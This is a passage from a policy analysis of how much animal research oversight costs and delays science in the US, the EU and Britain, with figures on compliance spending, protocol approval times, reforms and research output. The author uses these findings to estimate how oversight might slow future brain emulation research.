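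COGR asked only for spending on activities that began or expanded during those six years. Animal committees dated from the 1980s, so the cost of running them was already in each university's normal budget and was left out of the total. The main expenses COGR names are for other things, including the protection of human volunteers, conflicts of interest, hazardous waste, medical privacy and security against bioterrorism. Some of the money went to new business systems. COGR also excluded faculty members' unpaid time, and gives reviewing animal protocols as an example. The total is therefore far larger than the cost of animal rules, even though it omits most of that cost.

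The figures may also be unrepresentative, because the universities volunteered for the study and 21 of the 25 had medical centres. They sent in their figures by February 2003, so much of the total is a projection. COGR also had a reason to emphasise high costs, because the government capped how much of universities' administrative costs it would reimburse, and 24 of the 25 were already over the cap.

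### Who creates the burden

Thulin, Bradfield and colleagues (2014), in *The cost of self‐imposed regulatory burden in animal research*, accept that the federal rules of the 1980s made research dramatically more expensive while improving the animals' welfare. But they argue that many institutions add to the cost with overly complex compliance offices and policies that nobody requires. If they are right, universities could remove part of the burden without any change in the law.

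The 2018 COGR survey supports their claim that such additions are common. Half of COGR's 188 members responded, through administrators, who may find a form less burdensome than do the scientists who fill it in. Of the institutions that responded, 53% still renewed protocols every year for animals where the rules didn't require it. More than half required an exact number of animals, although federal rules accept an approximate one. 76% required a search for alternatives to painful procedures even for species outside the Animal Welfare Act, such as laboratory mice. The mouse team in the earlier example would probably have to do this search, although the law doesn't require it.

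A common explanation is that institutions add these steps because they fear penalties. DuBois and colleagues point out that a breach can lead to long investigations, fines and the suspension of research programmes. They add that federal sentencing guidelines reduce the penalties for institutions with effective compliance programmes, which gives universities a reason to build large ones. An administrator who abolishes a form saves each scientist an hour or two, but takes the blame if an inspector later asks for the missing record.

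COGR's evidence supports this reply only in part. Some institutions feared repercussions because the rules were unclear or because of past trouble with inspectors, and two reported significant pushback from the Department of Agriculture when they accepted approximate animal numbers. But many gave other reasons. They thought mice deserved the same care as rabbits, they found one standard for all species less confusing, or their software couldn't handle two standards. Sometimes a university had trouble with one investigator and responded by making a policy for everybody.

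Institutions may add paperwork more out of uncertainty about the rules than out of fear. Where OLAW had spelled out a faster procedure, most institutions used it. For example, 77% let a veterinarian approve certain protocol changes without sending them back to the committee. Only 44% accepted approximate animal numbers, and several of the others believed that the rules required exact ones. COGR concluded that institutions are more likely to cut paperwork when agencies give them clear directions. Clear directions would be hard to write for emulation oversight, because the first rules would have to define suffering in software before anyone agreed on how to recognise it. Cautious universities would probably fill the gaps with requirements of their own.

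Self-imposed work can't be the whole explanation, though. The American Physiological Society told OLAW that many institutions already used the available shortcuts and still found the burden of animal protocols excessive. The society isn't neutral, because it represents scientists who do this research, but its members are well placed to know. No one in this dispute has shown how many of the hours are required by law and how many are added by institutions.

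### What reform has changed

Complaints about duplicated rules are decades old. In 1999, at the request of a congressional committee, NIH convened a working group of scientists, veterinarians and university officials to look for savings. The group pointed out that every institution had its animal programme or facilities reviewed at least three times a year, twice by its own committee and once by the Department of Agriculture. Accredited institutions had another review every three years. Three organisations wanted annual reports with different contents, and the two sets of federal rules differed on how often to review a protocol. The group listed these problems but didn't estimate what they cost.

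Congress returned to the subject in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, a law meant to speed up medical research. It instructed NIH, with the Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to reduce the administrative burden on animal researchers without weakening the protection of animals or the credibility of results. The three agencies received about 19,240 comments on their first proposals. Most of the researchers who commented supported the proposals, while animal advocacy groups raised concerns. The agencies' *Reducing Administrative Burden for Researchers* (2019) sets out the changes they decided to make. The table shows the status of those changes in April 2026, based mainly on NIH's *21st Century Cures Act*.

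| Requirement | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Annual reports to NIH and USDA | Same reporting period and deadline since 2020 |
| Yearly protocol review under the Animal Welfare Act | Ended in December 2021 |
| Committee inspections every six months | Still compulsory, with guidance in 2024 on existing flexibility |
| Reporting breaches to OLAW | New guidance in 2025, with examples of what institutions need not normally report |
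| Faster ways to review protocols | Draft guidance in 2023, not yet final |
| Which animal work needs no committee review | Draft guidance in 2023, not yet final |
| Zebrafish larvae | Still protected from hatching |

The two changes that removed a mismatch between agencies, one in the annual reports and one in the yearly review, were both on the 1999 working group's list, and each took more than twenty years. In the zebrafish entry, researchers asked for protection to start at first feeding, as it does in Europe. OLAW invited comments in 2021 on other ways to reduce the paperwork but kept hatching as the starting point.

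The agencies kept the six-monthly inspections partly because a statute requires them. They also judged that fewer inspections would put animals at risk, since inspections had uncovered about 7% of the breaches that institutions reported to OLAW between 2017 and 2019, and 41% of institutions called inspections a critical part of their monitoring. FASEB (2019), a federation of biological research societies, had objected to the draft of this decision. It argued that inspections rarely reveal problems that daily checks would have missed, and that each one takes several hours just to schedule. The 7% figure could support either side. Most of the reported breaches came to light in other ways, but the figure doesn't measure how serious the breaches that inspections found were, or how many problems laboratories fixed because they knew an inspection was coming.

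OLAW and the Department of Agriculture then tried to find out whether the reforms had saved any work. Between June and September 2023 they sent a questionnaire to administrators at about 1,470 institutions, and 285 (19%) replied. NIH published the results in February 2026. About 70% of the institutions that hold an OLAW Assurance were using or planning to use at least one of the optional shortcuts.

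The reforms seem to have helped administrators more than researchers. Of the administrators, 52% thought OLAW's changes were very or extremely effective at reducing their own workload, but only 25% thought so for researchers, and 40% saw no reduction for researchers. The Department of Agriculture's changes, which included ending the yearly review, were rated slightly higher, at 60% for administrators and 33% for researchers. Researchers may also have benefited indirectly from the time administrators saved. About a quarter of the administrators said they could now give researchers significantly more help with new protocols, while about a third reported no increase.

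The respondents were administrators judging a workload that falls mostly on other people, and the agencies that made the reforms also ran the survey. It didn't ask anyone to count hours, so the percentages can't be converted into a saving. They are still a poor result for a law that Congress wrote to reduce investigators' workload. In *Survey Results*, NIH says it will survey administrators again and work with the Federal Demonstration Partnership to reach investigators.

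## Time spent waiting for approval

A laboratory that spends little on compliance can still lose months waiting for approval. Universities and regulators publish figures on the number of approvals and the wait for each, which are two of the quantities in the earlier formula for delay. These figures don't cover what scientists did while they waited, so the share of each wait that falls on the critical path is harder to estimate.

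### How long American committees take

Budda and Pritt (2020), in *Evaluating IACUCs*, searched the medical literature for studies assessing research oversight committees and found only 17 that evaluated American animal committees. Most figures for approval times therefore come from universities' own web pages. These may make approval look faster than it usually is, since slow committees have little reason to publish their times.

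Washington University in St. Louis took an average of 37 days to approve an animal research protocol in fiscal year 2023, according to its *Fiscal Year 2023 IACUC Office Metrics*, and 49 days in fiscal year 2026, according to its *IACUC Metrics*. The wait grew by about a third, although the university processed almost the same number of submissions in both years. Federal agencies were easing their rules over this period, so the cause was probably local.

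The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Processing Stats Report 2021* breaks the wait into stages. The college approved 93 new protocols and three-yearly renewals that year. Approval took an average of 33.5 days when designated members reviewed the protocol and 49 days when the full committee did. Of the 33.5 days, the protocol spent about ten with a veterinarian, seven with committee members and nearly twelve, or about a third of the wait, back with the scientist, who had to answer questions or make changes. The median was 27 days, because a few slow cases raised the average.

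Florida State University's *ACUC Review Time Data* includes three extreme cases from the 2025 fiscal year, protocols that took 93, 137 and 178 days. The university attributes these times to how long the investigators took to respond. A few slow protocols can badly distort the average at a university that approves only a small number of them. In Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* for its Bloomington campus, the average review time for new studies rose from 31 days in one quarter to 84 in the next, when the committee completed only five such reviews.

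Other universities publish typical approval times in their guidance for researchers. North Dakota State University's *Is it true IACUC protocol approvals are three months out?* (2025) gives an average of 28 days. The University of Illinois' *Timetable for Protocol Approval* also gives 28 days. The University of California, San Francisco's *FAQs* give an average of 10 to 12 weeks, about two and a half to three times as long. All these universities' committees follow the same federal policy.

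The wait for a change to an approved protocol depends mainly on who has to review it. At WashU in 2026, administrative changes cleared by office staff took 2.6 days on average, changes that a veterinarian could approve took 5.5 days, and changes that went to committee members took 29 days. Illinois reports a similar gap, with 2 days for minor amendments and 26 for significant ones. At UCSF, a modification takes two to eight weeks.

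### How often Europe meets its time limit

EU authorities have 40 working days to decide on a project, or 55 if it is complex. In its 2020 report on Directive 2010/63/EU, the European Commission said the limit was meant to help European research compete. The Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024) has the newest compliance figures, covering the 27 member states and Norway from 2018 to 2022. In 2018, 33% of decisions took more than 40 days, and in 2022, 25% did. The figure for 2017 was 40%.

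Waiting times differ greatly between countries, which the averages don't show. The table gives figures for eight countries, along with the number of separate bodies that evaluate projects in each.

| Country | Evaluating bodies | Decisions in 2022 | Over 40 days, 2018 | Over 40 days, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 112 | 0% | 0% |
| Poland | 12 | 880 | 0.2% | 0% |
| Belgium | 31 | 1,459 | 11% | 13% |
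| Spain | 93 | 1,668 | 11% | 15% |
| Germany | 23 | 2,538 | 16% | 21% |
| Italy | 1 | 843 | 81% | 49% |
| France | 89 | 2,901 | 90% | 58% |
| Portugal | 1 | 87 | 53% | 66% |

France accounted for nearly half of the decisions in 2022 that took more than 40 days. In the other countries combined, about 17% of decisions took that long.

Germany is the best-known case of delay, but its record is hard to interpret. In 2017, German authorities took more than 40 days over 3,000 of their 3,800 decisions, or 79%. The next year the reported share was 16%. It would be surprising if a system with more than 20 separate authorities had improved that much in one year, and the 2017 numbers look like rounded estimates. The European Commission had complained of inconsistent reporting in the first round and then moved countries to a standard online form, so part of the fall probably comes from better counting.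 By 2022 the share had risen to 21%.

A decision that takes more than 40 days may still be legal, since the authority may have extended the deadline to as many as 55 days. The European Commission says it can't tell how many of these decisions met the 55-day limit, or how long the rest took. A country where most decisions arrive on day 42 would therefore look worse in the table than one where a fifth take a year and the rest arrive within 40 days.

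Applicants can wait a long time even when the authority meets the limit, because the clock starts only when the application is complete. Suppose the mouse team from the earlier example applies on 1 March. Three weeks later the authority asks for a better explanation of why the experiment needs live animals, and the team sends one on 10 April. The authority then has until early June to decide, so the team could wait more than three months without the authority missing its deadline.

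National authorities don't all count this way. One country counted calendar days instead of working days, which makes decisions look later than they were. Slovenia, which had the highest share of late decisions in 2022 (92% of only 13), told the European Commission that it had counted from the first application instead of the complete one. Its figures are poor evidence of illegal delay, but they may be closer to the wait applicants experience.

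### Different delays under one law

ANIMPACT was an EU-funded project that studied the Directive's effects. *Impact of new legislation for animal protection in research*, from the EU's research results service CORDIS, reports that the project found important differences in the composition and organisation of the bodies that authorise animal experiments across Europe. The project's coordinator, Anna Olsson of the Institute for Molecular and Cell Biology in Porto, said that possible variations in how these bodies evaluate projects would be an important issue to address. The researchers ANIMPACT consulted were already worried about delays.

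The table doesn't show a simple link between the number of bodies that evaluate projects and the speed of their decisions. Finland and Portugal each have a single body, but Finland is always on time while Portugal usually isn't. Belgium has 31 bodies and does much better than Italy, which has one. The European Commission does warn, however, that a large number of authorities makes consistency harder.

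Countries told the European Commission that some approvals were delayed because the applications were complex, involved severe procedures or neglected the 3Rs. They also blamed a lack of administrative staff, infrequent committee meetings, old backlogs, applicants who had not yet paid the fee, and disruption from Covid-19. A government could fix most of these administrative problems without changing how well it protects animals.

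Some of the variation may come from the projects themselves, since countries that do more monkey research will have more difficult applications. Countries also define a project differently. But Italy cut its share of decisions that took more than 40 days from 81% to 49% in four years, and France from 90% to 58%, while the Directive's time limit stayed the same. So the delay depends on administration as well as on the rule. To predict the delay from a new oversight law, one would need to know how well the government will staff the authority, which can't be learned from the law's text.

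### The wait in Britain

While it was in the EU, Britain had one of the best records for prompt decisions. In 2017, only one of its 587 decisions took more than 40 days. The Animals in Science Regulation Unit, the part of the Home Office that issues licences, still aims to decide on a new project licence within 40 working days, or 55 for a complex one, according to its annual report for 2024. These service levels are the longest waits applicants should expect, so the average wait may be shorter.

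However, the 40 days apply to each review. If an inspector returns an application for changes, the revised version can take another 40 days. With one return, the regulator could take 80 working days, about 16 weeks, not counting the applicant's time on revisions.

An unclear application form can delay approval. The Animals in Science Regulation Unit's *ASRU operational newsletter, September 2025* (2025) acknowledges that inspectors had sent applications back because of confusing questions about the reuse of animals, which the unit has since rewritten. The earlier wording did not make animals any safer, but it put some applicants through another round of review.

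Changing an existing licence can take as long as getting a new one. In September 2025 the unit was processing licence amendments within 40 days and planned to review that figure once it had recruited more staff. Researchers could email about urgent or very simple changes, which the unit would try to process faster.

### Waiting at the start and waiting in the middle

A wait at the start of a project is often harmless, because it can overlap with the wait for a grant. An NIH procedure has allowed this since 2002, according to *Verification of IACUC Approval and the Just-in-time PHS Grant Process*.

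A company that already has funding doesn't need to wait for a grant decision. If its staff and equipment are also ready, the full wait for initial approval delays the project. At WashU's 49 days, that would add about 4.5% to a three-year project.

Waits in the middle of a project are harder to avoid because the team often can't apply until it has seen its first results, as with the unplanned drug in the earlier example. It can analyse existing recordings while it waits, but the project stops once that analysis is done.

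Amendments are also far more common than new protocols. An earlier edition of WashU's *IACUC Metrics* lists 1,977 amendments and 221 protocols approved in the 2022 fiscal year, or about nine amendments per protocol. Many of these were probably trivial, such as adding a student to the list of staff. The average wait for an amendment was 12 days, but it was 25 days for those that went to committee members and under five for the others. These averages imply that committee members reviewed roughly two in five amendments, or three to four per protocol.

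The Medical College of Wisconsin approved 164 amendments for experimental changes in 2021, just under two for each protocol or renewal. Approval took 23 days on average. In Britain in 2024, the Animals in Science Regulation Unit granted 472 new project licences and 905 amendments, also about two amendments per new licence.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the time that a typical project could lose to amendments if all work stopped during every wait.

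| Source | Reviewed amendments per approval | Wait for each | Length of approval | Possible time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WashU, 2022 | 3 to 4 | 25 days | 3 years | 7 to 9% |
| Medical College of Wisconsin, 2021 | 1.8 | 23 days | 3 years | 4% |
| Britain, 2024 | 1.9 | Up to 8 weeks | Up to 5 years | Up to 6% |

The actual loss is probably much smaller, because teams can do other work while they wait. If they could keep three-quarters of their work going, the loss would fall to between 1 and 2.5%. Many investigators also have another approved protocol to work on, since WashU had 707 protocols among 496 investigators in 2026. But an unlucky project might lose a whole group of mice during one wait, or need ten amendments instead of two. The averages are a poor guide to pioneering work, which probably needs more changes than a routine study because nobody knows in advance which methods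 will work.

Of the 27 countries that told the European Commission how they evaluate amendments, 20 said that an amendment that might make things worse for the animals goes through the same process as a new project, with the same 40-day limit. In Germany, a scientist who wants to make a change that doesn't harm the animals notifies the authority and can go ahead after two weeks, or sooner if the authority says it has no objection.

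Renewing a protocol's approval holds up research only if the renewal is late. *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews* (Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen, 2016) examined audits of animal protocols at US Department of Veterans Affairs research facilities. The proportion of protocols whose review had lapsed fell from 5.6% in 2011 to 2.7% in 2015. The rules forbid research during a lapse, but scientists carried on during nearly half of the lapses in 2012. In 2015 they did so in only 2 of 27. So although late renewals became less common, each was more likely to hold up research.

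### How researchers hide the wait

The simplest way to keep the wait from delaying research is to apply early. The University of Oregon's *Protocol Review* recommends that researchers submit a protocol at least 90 days before they plan to use animals. This works well for a team that knows what it wants to do, but a team that applies before settling its methods will probably need more amendments later and may lose some of the time it saved.

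Teams can also reduce waiting by writing a broad protocol that already covers changes they might want to make. British project licences authorise a whole programme of work, which may be one reason Britain made 587 decisions in 2017 while Germany made 3,800 and France 3,708. The European Commission warns against comparing these totals because countries define projects differently, but that difference is relevant here because broader licences mean fewer applications.

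American protocols have to be more specific, but committees can let researchers leave out details that don't affect the animals. According to COGR's *Animal Research Survey Results*, 65 of 93 institutions had reduced their demands for experimental details unrelated to animals' health and safety. If a protocol doesn't name the software that analyses the recordings, researchers don't have to amend it when they change the software.

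Committees can also shorten the wait by deciding some questions in advance. For example, once a committee has agreed on acceptable doses of an anaesthetic, a veterinarian can confirm that a new dose is within them. At WashU, changes of this kind took 5.5 days instead of 29. COGR found that 62 of 94 institutions had made review by designated members the default, so that ordinary protocols don't have to wait for a meeting. At Illinois, where the full committee meets once a month, about 85% of protocols are reviewed without it.

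Europe has a stronger form of standing approval. The Directive lets countries give one authorisation for a series of similar projects by the same user, called "multiple generic projects". Countries issued 2,528 of these authorisations between 2018 and 2022, about 3% of the total. Slovakia used them for 42% of its projects, while seven countries, including France and Sweden, used none.

But these standing approvals cover only work done to satisfy regulatory requirements, such as safety tests, or work that uses established methods for production or diagnosis. The mouse team's recordings are basic research, so the team would have to apply in the ordinary way.

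## Whether regulated research produced less, or better, science

The hours and weeks counted so far measure what laboratories put into research and don't show how much science came out. A team that loses 5% of its time to paperwork might publish 5% less. It might also drop its least promising experiment and lose almost nothing, or do better work because a committee made it think harder about the design. Finding out which of these happened requires looking at results, which very few people have tried to do.

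### What a measurement would need

Suppose a country brings in a new rule in 2013. Its laboratories published 1,000 papers on animal experiments in 2012 and publish 1,100 in 2018, so output has grown by 10%. But output might have grown by 15% without the rule. The usual remedy is to find a similar country that kept its old rules over the same years. If output there grew by 15%, then

effect of the rule ≈ 10% − 15% = −5 percentage points

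Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that the two countries would otherwise have grown at the same rate, so a careful researcher would check that they did before 2013 and that neither had a funding increase that the other did not.

Researchers have asked similar questions about other rules. Fink's *Ethics vs. Innovation?* (2007) compares embryo research laws across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and ITIF's *The Relationship Between Data Protection Regulation and Biopharmaceutical R&D* (2025) discusses a Finnish working paper on how privacy laws affect drug research. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of research output under Britain's 1986 Act or the EU's 2010 Directive. It is less clear whether anyone has done one for the 1985 amendments to the American Animal Welfare Act, which made oversight committees compulsory.

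One obstacle to comparing countries with and without new rules is that the rules arrived almost together. The American amendments date from 1985 and the British Act from 1986. Olsson, da Silva and colleagues, in *Protecting Animals and Enabling Research in the European Union*, describe a European directive, also from 1986, as one of the first common laws on animal protection across the member states. Few rich countries with large biomedical sectors kept their rules unchanged in those years.

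The 2010 Directive looks more promising, because countries started from very different places. Some already had a demanding system of project evaluation and changed little, while others had to build one from nothing. A researcher could compare the two groups. The trouble is that the effect is probably small and national output varies for many other reasons. Suppose that 13 countries had to build a system and 14 didn't, and that growth in output over five years typically varies between countries by about 10 percentage points for unrelated reasons. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone would move the comparison, is then

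10 × √(1/13 + 1/14) ≈ 3.9 points

The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 7.5 points either way. If the Directive had cut output by 5% in the countries that had to build a system, this study would probably not detect it. The 10 points are invented, and real countries may well vary by more, which would make the study even less likely to detect such a drop.

Another option is to compare fields within one country. Fly research, which the rules don't cover, could show how mouse research would have gone without them. But scientists who find the rules tiresome may switch from mice to flies. If mouse papers fall from 1,000 to 950 and fly papers rise from 1,000 to 1,050, the comparison shows a loss of 10 percentage points for mouse research, although only 5% of its papers moved to fly research and total output didn't change.

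### What British ministers knew

In July 1998 Lord Taverne asked the British government how it had assessed the 1986 Act's effect on the country's competitiveness in medical research and biotechnology. According to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, the Home Office minister Lord Williams replied that he didn't believe the Act unduly hampered research. He cited no assessment, but said an advisory committee was reviewing the Act after its first ten years. A trade minister gave much the same answer in the Commons later that month. In October an MP asked which scientific and industrial bodies the trade department had consulted about the Act's effect on competitiveness, and the minister replied that it had consulted none specifically on that question (Hansard, 1998). The Home Office had received complaints and was talking to companies.

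The critics offered no measurements either. In 2002 a House of Lords committee called for less bureaucracy, and the Lords debated its report the following year (Hansard 2003). The committee's chairman, Lord Smith of Clifton, said that some licence applications ran to many hundreds of pages, and that this put British universities and drug companies in an uncompetitive position. Lord Winston, a fertility scientist who held an animal licence, said he could get approval for work on large animals within two to three weeks in the United States, but that it took many months in Britain. He also objected that a scientist who sees something unexpected halfway through an experiment has to go back to the inspectors before following it up. Winston had worked under both systems, so his account of the waiting deserves some weight, but one scientist's experience of waiting times can't show how much less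 science Britain produced.

A rule that binds one country can also do serious harm to that country's researchers while hardly delaying the field, so long as rivals elsewhere are working on the same problem under lighter rules. A Danish scientist interviewed for the EU project ANIMPACT (2021) complained of waiting a year for permission while everybody else was publishing. That is a real loss to the scientist, but if a laboratory elsewhere publishes the same result, the world gets it at about the same time. If every leading country adopts the rule, no rival is left to make up the lost time. We therefore can't use complaints about competitiveness to estimate how much international oversight would delay an emulation.

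### Why counting animals doesn't measure science

Governments publish the number of animals that laboratories use each year, but this number doesn't show how much research the rules allowed. The Home Office's *The Government Reply to the Report of the House of Lords* (2003) states that the number had fallen significantly since 1987, the year after the Act, and presents this as progress on the 3Rs. A critic of the Act could take the same fall as a sign that Britain was doing less biology.

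One reason is that tests on cells and computer models can be quicker and more reliable than the animal tests they replace, according to the same reply. A company that switches to them uses fewer animals and may learn more. Sharing data has a similar effect, because nobody has to repeat a safety test that two regulators both accept.

Genetics, however, pushed the numbers up. Winston told the Lords that laboratories had to record every transgenic animal they produced, usually a mouse with an added or altered gene, even if it was healthy. He expected the number of such animals to rise rapidly. Suppose a team needs 20 mice with two altered copies of each of two genes. If each parent carries one altered copy of each gene, only one pup in 16 will qualify, so the team has to breed about 320 mice. About 300 of those would carry at least one altered copy and be recorded as transgenic, though the experiment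 needs only 20. A team that did the same experiment with a drug instead of altered genes would report only about 20 mice.

Even the number of approved projects is a poor measure of output. *Publication rates in animal research* followed 158 completed animal projects from two German university medical centres and found that 67% led to at least one publication, or 58% if doctoral theses were excluded. The projects that led to publications produced 1.4 each on average. So a country could approve the same number of projects and publish less, or approve fewer and publish just as much if the lost projects were among the third that would have led to no publications.

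Counting papers is one way to measure research output, but papers don't correspond one-to-one with approved applications. *Publication rate in preclinical research* traced papers back to approved applications and found that a single paper often included groups of animals that couldn't all have come from the same one. A scientist who combined three small projects into one paper after a rule change might therefore appear to have become less productive.

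### The European Commission's review of 2017

The largest official survey on the effects of animal rules on science came from the European Union. The Directive required the European Commission to review it by November 2017, and the Commission sent questionnaires to governments, organisations with an interest in animal research, and institutions that use, breed or supply animals. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2017) gives the results. All 28 governments replied, along with 52 organisations and 889 institutions, though some large institutions sent more than one reply. About 85% of the 889 used animals in science or academia.

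France supplied 34% of the institutional replies, and France, Italy and Germany together supplied more than 55%. The Commission therefore also analysed the replies without France and reported the differences where they were significant. But the questionnaire went only to institutions that still worked with animals in Europe, so the Commission couldn't correct for the absence of any that had stopped because of the rules.

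Forty percent of the institutions agreed that the Directive had improved the quality of science through new elements such as animal welfare bodies, designated veterinarians and systematic project evaluation, while 18% disagreed. Those who agreed credited better trained staff, closer monitoring of animals and the requirement to have every project evaluated. Many of those who disagreed said that their country already had these things. More than a third of the organisations thought it was too soon to tell, and 36% of the animal protection groups disagreed that science had improved.

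A second question was whether the Directive allowed high-quality research on animals to continue where it was still necessary. Nearly 70% of the institutions agreed and 5% disagreed. Among the organisations, 87% of those outside animal protection agreed, compared with 36% of the animal protection groups. Many of these groups objected that the wording implied research on animals could be of high quality.

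These answers make it unlikely that the Directive did severe damage to European biology. They can't reveal a modest slowdown, because an institution whose projects all take 5% longer can truthfully agree that the Directive allows good research to continue. Some of those who agreed also reported delays and limits on their work. One institution said that experiments on zebrafish and *Xenopus*, an African frog common in laboratories, had stopped because officials interpreted the law too strictly. Another respondent described delays, cancellations and transfers to other continents, and added, "It is difficult to evaluate the quality of research that did not take place."

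The Commission's staff concluded that the scrutiny and delays had harmed scientific output for some users, particularly in certain countries. They relied on what users had told them and gave no figure for the loss. Some facilities had also closed or merged in recent years, but the staff said nobody could determine whether bureaucracy had contributed. They thought the main causes were the general financial situation and the growth of facilities in Asia.

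The staff judged it far too early to measure an effect on the quality of science. The timetable supports their judgment. The Directive took effect in January 2013, but the last country passed its national law only in 2015, the common housing standards began in January 2017, and projects approved under the old rules could continue until the end of that year. In 2017 many European scientists had not yet applied for a project under the new system. A five-year project approved in January 2018 would finish in 2023, and its papers would take longer. In the study that traced papers back to applications, publications levelled off only after 60 months.

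The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament, the Council* (2017), which summarises the review, proposed no amendments and promised a full evaluation after 2019. The Commission could not yet identify an EU-wide trend in animal use, because countries had first published statistics in the new format in 2015 and few had supplied the required detail.

### Could welfare rules pay for themselves?

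Users and scientists often argue that good welfare produces good data. If they are right, better science offsets some of the cost of the rules, and counting only the paperwork would overstate their net cost. A number of institutions told the European Commission that animals vary less within an experiment when they are healthier and less stressed. A Danish scientist interviewed for ANIMPACT trained mice to watch a screen and press buttons. Mice in pain or under stress can't concentrate, so the scientist had a strong reason to keep them content.

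The saving could be substantial. For a simple comparison between two groups, a common rule of thumb gives the number of animals needed in each as

*n* ≈ 16 × (*σ* / *δ*)²

where *δ* is the difference that the experiment needs to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual animals vary. If *σ* and *δ* are equal, each group needs 16 mice. If calmer mice bring *σ* down by 10%, each group needs 13. Because the variation is squared, a 10% fall in variation saves about 19% of the animals.

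If mice and the work of handling them take up a quarter of a laboratory's budget, the 19% saving from a 10% fall in variation would be worth nearly 5% of the budget. That would roughly cover the compliance share, estimated earlier at about 5%. These inputs are assumptions, however, and as with the costs, only savings caused by the rules should count.

There is little evidence that the rules themselves improved data. Over half of the institutions in the 2017 review thought the new housing and care practices had improved animals' welfare, but that is an opinion about welfare. Showing an effect on data would require comparing the variation in similar experiments under the old and new standards, which the Commission didn't attempt.

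ANIMPACT researchers compared papers from before and after one field published its own guidelines on animal experiments, and found no obvious difference. The field did do better than a comparable one without guidelines at limiting how ill animals became before an experiment ended. The researchers concluded that the guidelines probably reflected what the field already did. The same pattern would mislead anyone who compared strict countries with lax ones, since the strict countries may have had careful scientists before the rules arrived.

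Other studies have compared papers over time, but they measure what scientists write about the rules. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* compared 250 papers from 2009 with 250 from 2018. The share with statements about reducing, refining or replacing animal use rose from 6.4% to 18.4%, and the share reporting that the work complied with the law rose from 87.6% to 96.8%. No paper in either year reported on replacement. *Methodological standards, quality of reporting and regulatory compliance in animal research* examined 490 studies of animals with a form of motor neurone disease and found that the odds of a good score for reporting legal compliance were about seven times higher in 2015 than in 2005.

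*Effects of Directive 2010/63/EU on research on wild-sourced animals* (Carrilho, von Merten and colleagues, 2024) reviewed European studies of captive wild mice from 2000 to 2022. A higher proportion of studies mentioned authorisation after the Directive, but the amount they reported about the animals' care or how they died did not change significantly. Mentioning authorisation takes only one sentence, so the increase is weak evidence that the experiments improved.

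Welfare and good data can also conflict. Some scientists in the ANIMPACT interviews worried that measures to protect the animals would interfere with their results. A team testing whether a drug extends the life of sick mice has to let some of them become very ill, because ending the experiment earlier would leave the question unanswered. Another Danish scientist complained that the licence required an old method of anaesthesia even though better ones had since appeared. The Directive doesn't require a new evaluation for a change like that, so the delay in adopting a better method probably came from national practice or from a misunderstanding of it.

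Pressure to use fewer animals also creates a risk that experiments will be too small. If a team cuts each group from 16 mice to 8, it may miss a real effect and waste all the mice it used. The scientists, companies and funders whom ANIMPACT interviewed widely shared this worry. One British scientist calculated that each group needed five or six animals but used eight in case something went wrong. Others said that some experiments never happened because they would have needed too many animals.

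### What the committees contribute

Apart from housing and pain relief, the rules might improve science if review committees spot badly designed experiments before anyone runs them. In *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, Varga (2013) looked for evidence on how well animal committees work and narrowed 223 references to 19 empirical studies. Most dealt with who sits on the committees or how members reach decisions. The few that looked at outcomes counted approvals or checked whether scientists complied. Varga concluded that almost nothing was known about how well the committees protect animals.

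The most troubling results concern how consistently committees judge protocols. In a 2001 experiment by Plous and Herzog, which Varga describes, 50 American committees each judged three real protocols that another committee had already reviewed. The second committee's verdicts were not significantly related to the first's. Reviewers also disagreed significantly on every aspect they rated except the pain that the animals could expect, for which they had detailed criteria. For a 1989 study, Dresser sent four invented protocols to 32 American committees. They generally agreed that the protocols needed changes to limit pain and distress, but agreed less on how to judge whether the use of animals was justified.

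If two competent committees can't agree on which protocols are good, approval probably can't reliably select better science. A scientist with a weak design might get through at one university, while a scientist with a strong one might have to rewrite it at another. Both would still have to spend time on review. But review may still be useful. A committee can give sound advice on pain relief without being able to rank projects, and scientists may plan more carefully because they know someone will read the plan. Several of the people ANIMPACT interviewed said so. One Danish scientist thought that the time spent on applications usually made the experiments more efficient.

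The changes that committees ask for also suggest that committees mainly improve care. Hau and colleagues found that Swedish committees approved the great majority of applications from 1989 to 2000 but required changes to 18.1%, and most of the changes were refinements. In Canada, committee members concentrated on reducing harm and paid less attention to whether the research was justified, although official policy asks them to consider both. When Graham studied three American committees in 2002, members were understandably unclear about what they should assess, since the Animal Welfare Act regulations don't let committees set standards for research design.

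Committees may also approve plans that they can't properly judge. Nordgren and Röcklinsberg read the applications to use genetically modified animals that Swedish committees received in 2002. The committees often approved them even when information relevant to the ethical decision was missing, and the reasons for using modified animals were often unclear. In the 2017 review, some European users complained that the people who evaluated their projects lacked the scientific competence to improve them.

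Changing the law doesn't necessarily change reviewers' decisions. After Germany added animal welfare to its constitution, licensing authorities and committee members told Kolar and Ruhdel that their decisions had changed little or not at all. Clear criteria seem to have more effect, judging by how much better the American reviewers agreed on pain. Until there are comparable criteria for software, committees' decisions on emulations would probably vary more than those on mice.

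### What the missing evidence leaves open

No study has shown that animal rules slowed science, but that is evidence they didn't only if people looked in a way that could have found a slowdown. In the invented comparison of 27 countries, the margin of error was plus or minus 7.5 points. The burdens described in the last two sections suggest a loss of a few percent for most laboratories, and perhaps close to 10% for a company that could do no other work during its first wait. Most losses in that range would be too small to detect in national figures.

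So the record fits no loss, a loss of 3% or a loss of 7%, and even a small gain if calmer animals and better planning helped research more than the paperwork hindered it. A loss of a third or a half fits much less well, because it would probably have shown up even in crude comparisons, and nearly 70% of European users would be unlikely to have agreed that good research could continue.

The remaining range is wide enough to matter to someone who wants emulation to arrive early. A programme that would take twenty years without rules would take about seven months longer if oversight cut its rate of progress by 3%, and about eighteen months longer if the cut were 7%.

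## Research that moved to other species, methods or countries

A programme that finishes seven or eighteen months late still does the research it planned. Rules can also change the research itself, which a study that counts papers could miss. If a monkey laboratory closes in Germany and a similar one opens in China, the number of papers published worldwide may not change, but Germany has lost a laboratory and the monkeys live under different rules.

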